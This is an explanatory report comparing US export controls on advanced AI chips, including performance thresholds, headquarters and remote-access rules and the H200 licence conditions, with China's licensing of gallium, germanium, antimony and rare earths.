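# Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and China's Restrictions on Critical Materials

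## What do the chip and materials controls restrict?

The United States and China each restrict exports that the other's AI industry needs. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to export advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China and some other countries. Since August 2023 China has required a licence to export gallium and germanium, two minor metals used in electronics, and it has since extended the requirement to antimony, several rare earths and other materials. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues the chip controls, and China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issues the materials controls.

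Both governments changed their rules again in November 2026. BIS extended chip controls to some of the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). China extended its pause on rare earth export controls (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). It also extended the suspension of its near-ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027 (Wang, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

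### From refined metal to data centre

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H200, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models run on. Its supply chain includes the metals gallium and germanium. Gallium occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, at about 50 parts per million, and refineries recover it as a by-product. China makes 99 percent of the world's primary gallium (metal from ore, not scrap), according to the US Geological Survey summary *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). Germanium comes from zinc-refinery residues and coal ash, and China's share of primary output is 91 percent, according to *China Has Banned US Exports of Key Minerals for Computer Chips* (Valverde-Carbonell, 2024).

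Geology explains little of China's dominance in mineral production. China was the top producer of 39 of the 74 minerals it produced in 2023, but its share of world reserves was much smaller, the USGS found in *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026). Other countries also have ore, and their main obstacle to producing gallium is a lack of working plants to recover the metal.

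Manufacturers turn gallium into compounds such as gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, which are used in lasers and power electronics, including some of the equipment that powers and connects processors in a data centre. The processors themselves are made of silicon and contain very little gallium.

The leading designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) are American, and so are Cadence and Synopsys, which sell the software for laying out circuits. Blank silicon wafers come mainly from Japan, and also from South Korea, Germany and other places listed in Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain*. Fabrication, the printing of circuits onto the wafer, happens mostly in Taiwan. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that one company there, TSMC, does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced fabrication. TSMC depends on a Dutch company, ASML, which is the only supplier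 of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, according to MacroPolo's guide to the semiconductor industry.

A finished processor die is of little use without memory fast enough to supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies, and three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts memory at about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip by the end of 2025. China has a large packaging industry, but it is strongest in conventional packaging.

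The processor die is fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, and packaging follows about 8 weeks before shipment. In 2025 the four American designers used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor dies, according to Epoch AI. Memory and packaging therefore limited production that year.

Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, build the accelerators into servers, and data-centre operators install the servers by the thousand. The United States has the largest share of those data centres. The two governments' rules act at different points along this chain:

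| Step | American rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Refined metals and their compounds | None of note | Licences for listed materials |
| Refining and processing technology | None of note | Licences or bans for listed technology |
| Chip design | Licences for some software and technology; checks on designers who order from foundries | None of note |
| Fabrication | Licences for chipmaking tools | Licences for some materials that go into tools |
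| High-bandwidth memory | Licences | None of note |
| Packaging | Checks on whose chips a packaging firm handles | None of note |
| Accelerators and servers | Licences, depending on performance, destination and where the buyer has its headquarters | Licences for some materials in components |
| Use of the data centre | Licences for chips that will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries | None of note |

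The last row matters because a developer can use a chip without owning it or being in the same country. AI capacity means the computing power that a country's or company's developers can use to train and run AI models, wherever the chips are. A Shanghai company that rents accelerators in Malaysia therefore adds to Chinese AI capacity, while a Shanghai data centre that is idle because it lacks electricity does not. BIS now regulates partly on this basis. It announced the November rule, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments.

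Materials controls affect AI capacity less directly than chip controls do. They reduce it only if a shortage of some metal causes manufacturers to build fewer accelerators, servers or data centres, or to build them later.

### The laws behind the controls

The U.S. and Chinese governments both base their rules on dual-use items, a broad category of goods, materials and technologies with civilian and military uses. The definition in the U.S. Code (2019) also covers uses related to terrorism and law enforcement, and the Chinese definition includes anything that adds to "military potential".

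The legal basis for US chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act requires the president to control exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, and it applies to foreign companies as well as American ones. BIS relies on it for the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Without that rule, US controls might not cover an accelerator shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese buyer. The act also lets BIS change its rules without asking for public comment, so a new restriction can take effect the day it is published.

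China's counterpart is the National People's Congress's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). It requires licences for listed items and lets the authorities ban exports to a named country, organisation or person. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) added detail and put MOFCOM in charge of dual-use items. It took effect on 1 December 2024, and two days later MOFCOM issued its near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States. Under the regulation's version of the foreign direct product rule, MOFCOM may require foreign companies to follow Chinese rules when they pass on certain dual-use items of Chinese origin, or dual-use items that they made abroad with Chinese materials or technology.

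### Licences, end users and end uses

An export licence is a government's permission to send a given item to a given buyer. The licence requirement sets out when an exporter needs one, and the review policy sets out how officials decide on applications. A government can change the review policy without changing the requirement.

Until January 2026, applications to export the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance to China met a presumption of denial, meaning officials refused them unless there was a strong reason to approve. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved these applications to case-by-case review, in which officials judge each one on its merits, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions. The exporter still needs a licence. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year, since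 companies are more likely to apply when they have some chance of success. A presumption of denial therefore stops some trade by discouraging applications, and a count of refusals leaves that trade out.

The same distinction caused some confusion over gallium. In December 2024, MOFCOM added a presumption of denial to its 2023 licence requirement. It suspended the presumption in November 2025, after a trade truce that the White House had described as "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". But *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, an analysis by Hart and Funaiole for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the suspension notice did not mention the 2023 requirement, so exporters still had to apply for licences.

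The work this involves depends on the type of licence. Under the State Council's regulation, a single licence covers one export to one end user and lasts at most a year. A general licence covers repeated shipments to one or more end users for up to three years. MOFCOM offers general licences only to exporters with a working compliance system, a record of exporting the item and a fairly stable set of customers. It has 45 working days to decide on an application, but time spent on expert opinions or site visits does not count, and there is no limit when a case has to go to the State Council, so an exporter can lawfully be kept waiting much longer than nine weeks.

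Officials on both sides want to know who will finally use an item (the end user) and for what (the end use). They worry about diversion, the movement of an item to a buyer or use that the licence or the rules do not allow. A Chinese exporter must submit documents on the end user and end use, and the foreign customer must promise not to change the use or pass the item on without MOFCOM's consent. MOFCOM may then verify this. A customer that does not cooperate can be put on a watchlist, which rules out general licences and removes the time limit on decisions.

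For H200 exports, the United States requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment and confirm that the chips perform as the application states. Because prohibited users can access chips remotely, the exporter must also list remote users from China and seven other places, and the buyer must screen its own customers.

### Formal scope and practical effect

A rule's formal scope is the set of countries, buyers and uses its text covers. Its practical effect is how it changes the supply, price and delay a particular buyer faces.

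An export control can have the same formal scope for two firms but cause problems for only one of them. In a hypothetical case, a country requires a licence to export a polishing powder to any destination. One foreign lens maker sells only to camera companies and gets a general licence within a month. Another sells a tenth of its lenses to its country's army, waits eight months for each shipment and pays a dealer triple the price in the meantime.

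Trade in gallium has differed from the written controls in both directions. China's near-ban on gallium for the United States was in force for most of 2025, yet Schnebele estimates that US gallium imports more than doubled that year, from 11 to 25 tonnes, at an average price about 30 percent higher. Little of it came directly from China. Hart and Funaiole think much of it was metal that other countries had recovered from scrap, which would still trace back to Chinese refineries. Direct supply did not return after China suspended the near-ban. AXT, a producer of gallium arsenide wafers with factories in China, reported that it generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but had received none for its gallium arsenide customers in the United States. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026. Customs records for such a small market are patchy,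 and Hart and Funaiole warn against relying on them too heavily, but the prices and company reports are consistent with them.

### Why a chip and a metal make different tools

According to the U.S. Code, export controls are generally less effective when one country applies them alone to items that are widely available elsewhere. Neither advanced accelerators nor gallium is easy to get elsewhere, but they differ in most other respects as targets for controls.

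The most obvious difference is price. An accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025. The world produced about 900 tonnes of primary gallium that year. All of it would cost about $1.7 billion even at the record price of 2026, and much of it goes into products unrelated to AI. The United States imported $15 million of the metal in 2025. A materials control does its serious damage by cutting off or delaying supply, because a company that needs a few kilograms for an expensive product can absorb a tripled price. Such a small market also gives private investors little reason to build a rival refinery, particularly when Chinese producers already have nearly twice the capacity they use.

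China refines gallium domestically, and its customs officers can hold a shipment at the port if the exporter has no licence. The United States, by contrast, designs the leading chips but depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea and machines from the Netherlands to make them. Its chip controls therefore need either the cooperation of other governments or rules that apply outside the United States.

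Both chips and gallium get past the controls, but in different ways. Inspectors can count and test accelerators, whereas gallium moves in small lots that look like many other metals. In July 2025, an American company reported that Chinese suppliers were mislabelling gallium and sending it through third countries, according to Hart and Funaiole. Customers can also avoid the chip controls by using chips over a network without moving them, which is not possible with a metal.

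Manufacturers use up gallium and must keep buying more, so MOFCOM can tighten or loosen supply from one month to the next. Accelerators, by contrast, can keep working for years after delivery, regardless of what BIS decides about later shipments.

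## How do American rules decide who may buy advanced AI chips?

An exporter of AI chips works through four tests: how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to, where the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and what the buyer will use it for. A chip below the performance limits rarely needs a licence. A chip above them needs one if the destination, the headquarters or the use is on BIS's list. Applied to Nvidia's H200 at the start of December 2026, the tests gave these results:

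| Buyer | Licence needed? | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, for its data centre in Shanghai | Yes; case-by-case review if the exporter meets a list of conditions | Destination |
| Chinese company, for its data centre in Frankfurt | Yes; presumption of denial | Headquarters |
| German company, serving European customers from Frankfurt | No | None applies |
| German company, renting a large cluster in Frankfurt to a Chinese AI developer | Yes; case-by-case review | Use |
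| Malaysian company, serving local customers in Malaysia | Yes | Destination |
| American company, serving local customers in Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report the sale | Destination, with an exclusion for American buyers |

A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of importing an H200 into Shanghai than of owning one in Frankfurt. The rules produce this odd result because BIS has added them one at a time since October 2022, usually to close a gap in the earlier ones.

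### The chip's performance

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, the chip can perform per second at its peak. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and an AI model's computation consists largely of this step. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers, and including it keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works faster on shorter, less precise ones. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest counts.

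An exporter can usually calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from its data sheet by multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is the same.

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that reached both a processing score of 4,800, calculated much like TPP, and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 narrowly exceeded the first limit and exactly met the second. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in processing power for AI work but had slower interconnects.

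*Where the Chips Fall*, CSIS's history of the controls under President Biden, faults BIS for underestimating how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. It also says BIS relied too much on interconnect speed, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale.

In October 2023 BIS removed interconnect speed from the test and added performance density, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the strictest category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

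The density limit stops a manufacturer from cutting a powerful chip into smaller ones and selling the pieces. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only about 4,000, but its density would still be about 19, more than three times the limit.

A second, less strict category covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, to fall just outside it. The chip was legal to sell in China without a licence until 2025, when the US government restricted it and then reversed that decision. Any published limit gives chipmakers a reason to design chips that fall just short of it. The H20 was also better at running finished models than its TPP suggests, because that work depends heavily on memory speed, which TPP doesn't measure.

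### Chips made outside the United States

BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to control chips that go straight from a Taiwanese factory to a foreign buyer. The rule has a product test and a destination test. A foreign-made chip meets the product test if it exceeds the performance limits and was made either directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment comes from such technology. Practically every leading accelerator meets this test because TSMC uses American tools and its customers use American design software.

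The destination test has expanded since October 2022, when it covered chips going to China. A year later BIS added other countries, as well as buyers headquartered in China. In January 2025, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended the test to the whole world. BIS has since abolished most of that rule, but Morrison Foerster points out that it kept the worldwide reach.

The rules' worldwide reach places the chip under American jurisdiction, and the exporter then applies the other tests to determine whether the sale needs a licence. BIS needs that jurisdiction for its newest control. Without it, a server that went from Taiwan to Frankfurt might fall outside American law, and BIS could hardly require a licence on the grounds that the German owner had a Chinese customer.

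### Destination and headquarters

BIS sorts countries into groups. For advanced AI chips, the most restricted group is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS treats Macau the same way and counts Hong Kong as part of China.

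The October 2023 revision, which took effect that November, extended the licence requirement to about 40 more countries in groups D:1 and D:4, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS was worried more about chips passing through those countries to China than about the countries' own AI industries.

The same revision introduced the headquarters test. Exporters need a licence to sell to any buyer that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the chips are going. Before November 2023, a Beijing company could have H100s delivered to its own data centre in Tokyo and use them from Beijing. Since then the exporter has needed a licence, because the buyer is headquartered in China.

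The test is easy to apply because an exporter can usually find out where a company has its headquarters. But it is also fairly easy to avoid, since Chinese investors can own much of a Singaporean company that has no Chinese parent, and a founder can move a head office. To address this, the November 2026 rule requires exporters, data centres and foundries to check for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The separate Affiliates Rule would restrict firms that are at least half-owned by companies on US restricted lists, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

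### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office the Biden administration tried a different approach. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. It also introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)

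The rule then sorted the world into three tiers by means of exemptions and quotas:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, faced almost no limits. Companies with headquarters there could use a licence exception.
- Most other countries, from Poland and Switzerland to India and Brazil, had a default quota of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s.
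- China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries remained under a presumption of denial.

Each buyer in the middle tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, outside the quota under an exception for small orders. The exporter had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more under this exception, according to a summary on JD Supra. Large cloud companies could apply for a trusted status that let them build beyond the quota. An American or allied company with that status could place no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

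The rule formally covered the whole world, but in practice it mainly affected the middle tier. A German buyer would have noticed little, while a Polish buyer would have had to compete for part of a national quota.

The chip industry objected strongly. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained that the administration had not formally consulted companies and called the framework "poorly calibrated". It also rejected BIS's assurance that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology. Several foreign governments disliked the tiers they were placed in.

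Most of the AI Diffusion Rule's obligations were due to begin on 15 May 2025. Days before, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. But it did not formally rescind the rule for another year and a half, and exporters could not be sure which older requirements still applied. In 2026 BIS had to confirm that the headquarters test predated the rule and remained in force, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. The administration formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. This ended the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and several of the exceptions, and restored the earlier requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

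### Selling the H200 to China

The move to case-by-case review in January 2026 loosened the controls for China itself. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits, AMD's MI325X is just below them, and Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H200, exceeds both. The bandwidth limit partly corrects the weakness that the H20 had exposed.

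The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip for China that falls just below the ceilings, as it did with the A800 and H20.

To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must:

- report how many of the chips it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States, give the chip's specifications, and explain any changes to them since launch;
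- show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users;
- show that the total computing power it exports to China and Macau in this model is no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers;
- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes, and that no prohibited party will buy them or use them remotely;
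- obtain the buyer's procedures for screening customers and give them to BIS;
- list any intended remote users from China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela;
- verify, if the buyer rents out computing power, that the buyer will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, or give prohibited parties access to them;
- describe the physical security at the buyer's site;
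- have an independent American laboratory test each shipment, by sample, in the United States.

The laboratory must have no stake in the sale beyond its testing fee. BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

The 50 percent cap is less strict than it looks because it counts every unit shipped to American customers since the model's launch. A company that had shipped 600,000 of a chip in the United States over two years could immediately export up to 300,000 to China.

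The supply condition could do more to limit exports, depending on how officials read it. It specifically protects foundry capacity, but memory and packaging were the scarcer inputs in 2025. An H200 for China uses memory that could have gone into a newer chip for an American customer. Only the broader promise not to delay American orders covers that use of memory, and it is hard to prove that one customer's order delayed another's when a manufacturer has a backlog of orders for all its products.

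President Trump announced in December 2025 that the US government would receive 25 percent of H200 sales to China. The export conditions do not include this payment, and charging it directly would have been legally risky because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Instead, on 14 January 2026, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, with exemptions for chips going into American data centres. The new review policy covers only exports from the United States, and the laboratory test must take place there, so an H200 from Taiwan must enter the United States, and incur the tariff, on its way to China.

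Everything outside this route stayed under a presumption of denial, including direct shipments from Taiwan to China and sales to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. This explains the strange treatment of Shanghai and Frankfurt. It makes some sense for the government, since American officials can inspect, count and tax a chip that passes through the United States. But the stated purpose of chip controls is to limit what Chinese developers can do with the chips, and the location makes little difference to that.

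The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the policy helps China build better frontier models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have. It also describes renting chips over the cloud as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy them.

### Renting computing power abroad

Until November 2026, BIS had no general control on renting out advanced chips over a network. It had said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power this way was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer needed a licence to buy H100s for a data centre in Johor, but it could rent them there from a Malaysian owner without one.

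The November rule changed this. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of holding up action for months.

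BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. It refers to "super intelligence" chips because an executive order required agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

The central provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a D:5 country. A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS reviews applications case by case.

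The control still applies to the chips and not to the rental service, so BIS can keep most of its old position on cloud computing. It also covers chips that are already installed, because US export regulations treat a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. If a Thai data centre buys chips for local banks and later rents a large share of them to a company in Shenzhen, the chips stay where they are, but the data centre needs a licence at that point.

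The control also does not cover data centres in the United States, because installing a server there is not an export. The Institute for Security and Technology mentions a bill in Congress that would extend export control law to cover some remote access to American data centres.

Morrison Foerster's summary adds several details:

- The control covers accelerators, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.
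- Linked data centres count as one. These are sites that a network joins so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- There is no exemption for foreign-made equipment with only a small share of American content.
- Shipments already on their way had a conditional grace period of 30 days.

The provision on linked data centres addresses an obvious way around the threshold. An operator could put 10 million TPP in each of three buildings and rent all of it to one Chinese customer. To train a single model across all three, someone would have to connect the buildings, and their combined 30 million TPP would exceed the limit. But if the customer wants only to answer users' questions with a finished model, the buildings can work separately, and the provision may not apply.

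BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat. This is a significant concession to Chinese internet companies with customers abroad. It may be hard to police, since a company can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily take back chips already in Malaysia, but it can restrict future purchases, so an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation has a strong reason to comply. In the rule, BIS also takes positions on whether such arrangements were lawful in the past. Morrison Foerster describes those positions as significant but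 contestable.

### How many chips reach the threshold?

The number of chips that it takes to pass 12,000,000 TPP depends heavily on the model. These figures use Nvidia's published peak speeds:

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | 334 |
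| B300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

Nvidia usually sells the H100 in servers of eight chips, so an operator would reach the limit with its 95th server. The B300 comes in racks of 72, and the third rack would take the operator past the limit.

TPP counts only a chip's highest score across bit lengths. The B300 is roughly as fast as the B200 at 8 or 16 bits, but its 4-bit arithmetic is much faster, so its TPP is higher. A developer that trains in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers would therefore reach the threshold with B300s while getting only about 60 percent of the useful computing that B200s could provide.

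The threshold is low compared with the clusters of leading AI companies, but it still allows substantial training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of H800 time to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The H800 has about the same TPP as the H100, so a cluster of 758 chips, the largest that stays under the threshold, could repeat that run in about five months. A Chinese developer can rent a cluster of that size without the provider needing a licence under this provision, but could not train a 2026 frontier model on it in any reasonable time.

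A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as chips become more powerful, because fewer of them fit under it. The rule can now cover a small cloud company that rents out three racks. This may put pressure on BIS to raise the threshold, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be key issues in companies' comments.

### Five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence for any sale of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of the sale's size or the final customers. BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has also warned that it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or a worse position in the export control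 system.

This destination requirement does not apply to buyers that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exclusion covers only the destination requirement, so the use test would still apply if Microsoft rented more than 12,000,000 TPP in Johor to a Chinese company.

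For a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers, the current rules are stricter in one respect than the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let it receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. But Malaysia no longer faces a national quota, so the outcome depends on how quickly and generously BIS handles applications.

The country requirement also partly makes up for the weakness of the headquarters test. If a Singaporean company hides its Chinese owners, an exporter may conclude in good faith that the headquarters test does not apply. The exporter now has to apply for a licence anyway, so government officials can look at the buyer before the chips leave. But every honest buyer in the five countries has to go through the same process.

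### Orders to foundries

A company can also obtain AI chips by designing its own and paying a foundry such as TSMC or Samsung to make them. The foundry sees the layout but may not know what the chip is for. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore reversed the burden of proof. BIS presumes that any logic chip a foundry makes with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is a restricted AI chip.

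The foundry could rebut the presumption if BIS had approved or authorised the designer, or if either the foundry itself or a BIS-approved packaging company verified that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion. Transistor count is a crude measure, but a manufacturer can estimate it without knowing how the chip performs.

The November rule limits designers to the approved or authorised designer route if they are based in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five new ones, or if their ultimate parent has its headquarters there. 이 (2026) explained the reasoning in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. Chinese investors could set up a front company in Southeast Asia, divide a large design into chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese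 foundry. The chips could then be recombined through packaging.

Small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor routes, according to 이, and six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean. The change therefore affects more than Chinese front companies. A start-up in Singapore that designs an ordinary networking chip on a modern process must now get US government approval, or use an approved or authorised designer, before a foundry can rebut the presumption. A competitor in Seoul can still rely on a transistor count.

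## How do Chinese rules decide who may buy restricted materials?

China's basic rule requires an export licence for certain materials, whichever foreign country the buyer is in. A Chinese refinery therefore needs a licence from MOFCOM to sell a kilogram of gallium to a German company, although the same company can buy an Nvidia H200 without an American licence. Other rules, and MOFCOM's judgement of each application, then determine which buyers may receive the materials.

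Public accounts often merge four layers of control, which makes it hard to see what changes when MOFCOM suspends one of them:

- worldwide licensing, under which exporters need a licence to send listed materials to any country;
- the US clause of December 2024, under which MOFCOM refused in principle to license gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States;
- the military ban, also of December 2024, which forbids exports of any dual-use item to US military users;
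- the October 2025 rules, which extend Chinese licensing to some goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths.

Worldwide licensing and the military ban are in force. MOFCOM has suspended the US clause and the October 2025 rules until January 2027.

### Licences for every destination

MOFCOM began by restricting exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023, then added graphite that December and antimony in September 2024. In February 2025, its Announcement 10 added tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. In April 2025, Announcement 18 added seven of the rare earths, a group of 17 metals with similar chemistry: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Some of the seven are used in strong magnets.

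The requirement applies to particular forms of each material. For samarium, MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第18号* (2025) lists the metal, five alloys, three kinds of sputtering target, samarium-cobalt magnets, the oxide and other compounds. A sputtering target is a block of material that a machine bombards to knock off atoms, which form a thin film on a wafer or another surface.

MOFCOM does not require export licences for electronic components and products made from the controlled magnets, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A Chinese factory can therefore export a hard drive without a licence, even if it would need one to export the magnet inside. This gives foreign manufacturers some reason to buy finished components from China instead of making their own.

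China merged its older lists of dual-use items into a single national list in December 2024. The list had about 700 items at the time, and MOFCOM said the merger did not change what was controlled, according to ChemRadar's *商务部解答《中华人民共和国两用物项出口管制清单》* (2024). A State Council regulation also lets MOFCOM impose temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years and extend them twice, for a total of up to six years. Under the Export Control Law, an unlisted item also needs a licence if the exporter knows, or should know, that it may endanger national security or contribute to terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

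The Chinese regulation lets MOFCOM rate destinations by risk and adjust its controls to match, but does not require it to publish the ratings. An exporter can see that gallium needs a licence for both Canada and Germany, but not whether officials will examine the Canadian application more closely. By contrast, BIS publishes the country groups that chip exporters must check.

### Announcement 46

Both rules that name the United States come from MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), a notice of 3 December 2024 usually called Announcement 46. Its first clause prohibits exports of dual-use items to US military users or for military uses. Under the second clause (the US clause), which is worded less strictly, MOFCOM "in principle" will not permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials (synthetic diamond and similar materials for cutting and grinding)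 to the United States. For graphite, the US clause requires only stricter checks on end users and end uses.

Since MOFCOM suspended the US clause in November 2025, American buyers have needed licences on the same formal terms as everyone else.

The military ban applies to every dual-use item, so it covers far more goods than the US clause, but it applies to fewer buyers. The English translation could be read as banning exports for military use anywhere in the world. Pillsbury takes it to mean US military uses, which fits the announcement's title.

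Announcement 46 does not define "military user" or "military use". MOFCOM could, for example, treat a wafer maker that supplies both phone and radar manufacturers as a civilian buyer with one forbidden use, or as a military user that may buy nothing. A cautious exporter therefore has to ask whom its customers supply.

Under the notice, any person or organisation, in any country, that passes Chinese-origin items to American buyers in violation of either clause can also face legal action. While the US clause is suspended, this mainly affects sales to military buyers. But a Japanese trader that bought gallium under a Chinese licence still needs permission to resell it to a civilian company in Texas, because the end user's promise not to pass the metal on without permission does not depend on the US clause.

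MOFCOM has limited means of investigating a resale abroad, in Osaka for example. Since July 2026 it has encouraged the public to report violations, including shipments routed through third countries to avoid the controls, according to CTILS's *China strengthens export controls on strategic minerals, dual‑use items* (2026).

### Buyers that MOFCOM names

MOFCOM can also bar individual buyers, whatever their country. It keeps a control list of importers and end users that have broken its end-use rules, that may endanger China's security or interests, or that would use dual-use items for terrorism. Chinese exporters need special approval to sell the items concerned to a listed company.

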